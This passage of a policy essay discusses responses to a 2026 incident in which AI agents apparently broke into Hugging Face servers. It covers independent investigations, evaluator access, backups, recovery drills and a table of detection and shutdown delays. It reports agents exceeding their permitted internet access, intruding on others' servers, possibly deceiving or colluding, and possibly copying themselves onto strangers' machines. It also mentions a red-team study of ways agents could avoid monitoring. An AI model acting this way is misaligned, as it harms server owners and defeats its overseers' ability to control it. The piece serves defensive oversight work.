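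Companies tend to leave out their own mistakes when they report on themselves. A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should find out, among other things, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes.

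Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR's own investigation in August had much less access than this. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI had the most to lose on these questions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The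 NTSB can demand evidence, and airlines can't choose which questions it asks. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack, which may come closer to the NTSB's kind of investigation.

Since then, both leading companies have given evaluators longer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. These terms improve on those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which let any company withdraw partway through. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

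An evaluator who already has a desk and a login at the company can start reading records on the day of an incident, without weeks of negotiation. But this access doesn't give the evaluator authority to stop a run, and both arrangements exist because the companies chose them. The public may also learn of a weakness long after it matters. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, described several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. Some delay is sensible, because a description of an unfixed weakness also helps an agent that reads it.

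### Recovering

A backup is useful only if it was made before the agents arrived. In OpenAI's case, agents left their first message on the package service 68 days before the decisive alert. A company that deleted its nightly backups after a month would have had none from before that message. Some backups should therefore be older than the longest plausible delay in detection, and stored off the network, where an agent can't alter them.

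A server that happened to be offline helped the shipping company Maersk recover after the NotPetya malware wiped its computers in 2017. Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could log in to its network, and only one, in Ghana, survived, because a power cut had disconnected it. With that server's data, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days.

Physical services may have to run without computers in the meantime, as Ukraine's electricity grid did in 2015. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro ran some plants by hand after a cyberattack in 2019. Neither could have done this if its experienced staff had left without being replaced. Organisations can preserve this ability by setting a target and testing whether they can meet it. Britain requires its electricity system operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within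 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all of it within five days. A hospital could set a similar target for working without its AI agents.

Governments' existing plans for cyberattacks would help with part of the problem. The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. In June 2024 its cybersecurity agency held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry practised responding to a security incident involving an AI system. Loss of control raises extra difficulties. There may be nobody to arrest or negotiate with. Officials may also need a developer's help to recognise its model, and the developer may not know that its model is involved.

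An exercise based on the July attack would be cheap to run. It could start with Hugging Face discovering the attack on a summer weekend, then measure how long participants take to find out whose agents are responsible, who has the authority to stop them, and how to reach that person. OpenAI said after an earlier outage that it was planning regular disaster recovery drills, so AI companies are at least familiar with such exercises.

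### Which delays are technical

The table ranks the main delays from longest to shortest, using July 2026 where possible.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning machines whose owners do nothing | Years, as with Conficker | Authority and incentives |
| Acting on internet access that OpenAI staff had seen | 54 days | Authority and incentives |
| Publishing a full account after the first announcement | 36 days | Partly technical, partly the company's choice |
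| Reporting an ordinary incident under SB 53 | Up to 15 days | Law |
| Shutting down the last version of the model family | 10 days | Mostly technical |
| Noticing the attack on Hugging Face | 8 days | Incentives, since suitable monitors existed but were not running on these tests |
| Connecting the decisive alert to Hugging Face | About 1 day | Technical |
| Pausing after a severe alert, under OpenAI's new rule | Up to 30 minutes | Authority, which the rule largely settles |

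The two longest delays come from authority and incentives, and better detection software would not have shortened either much. Monitoring uses computing power and a pause takes time away from research. In June, a pause would have burdened different people from those whose servers the agents later broke into. OpenAI has since accepted more of these burdens, but it could change its mind if a competitor did not do the same.

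The ranking leaves out the time it would take to detect copies of an agent on strangers' machines, because nobody has measured it. Copies running today might set off a decoy within hours or go unnoticed for months. Inside a company, the quickest improvement is to decide before the next alert who can stop a run, and to make sure that person won't suffer for stopping one unnecessarily.
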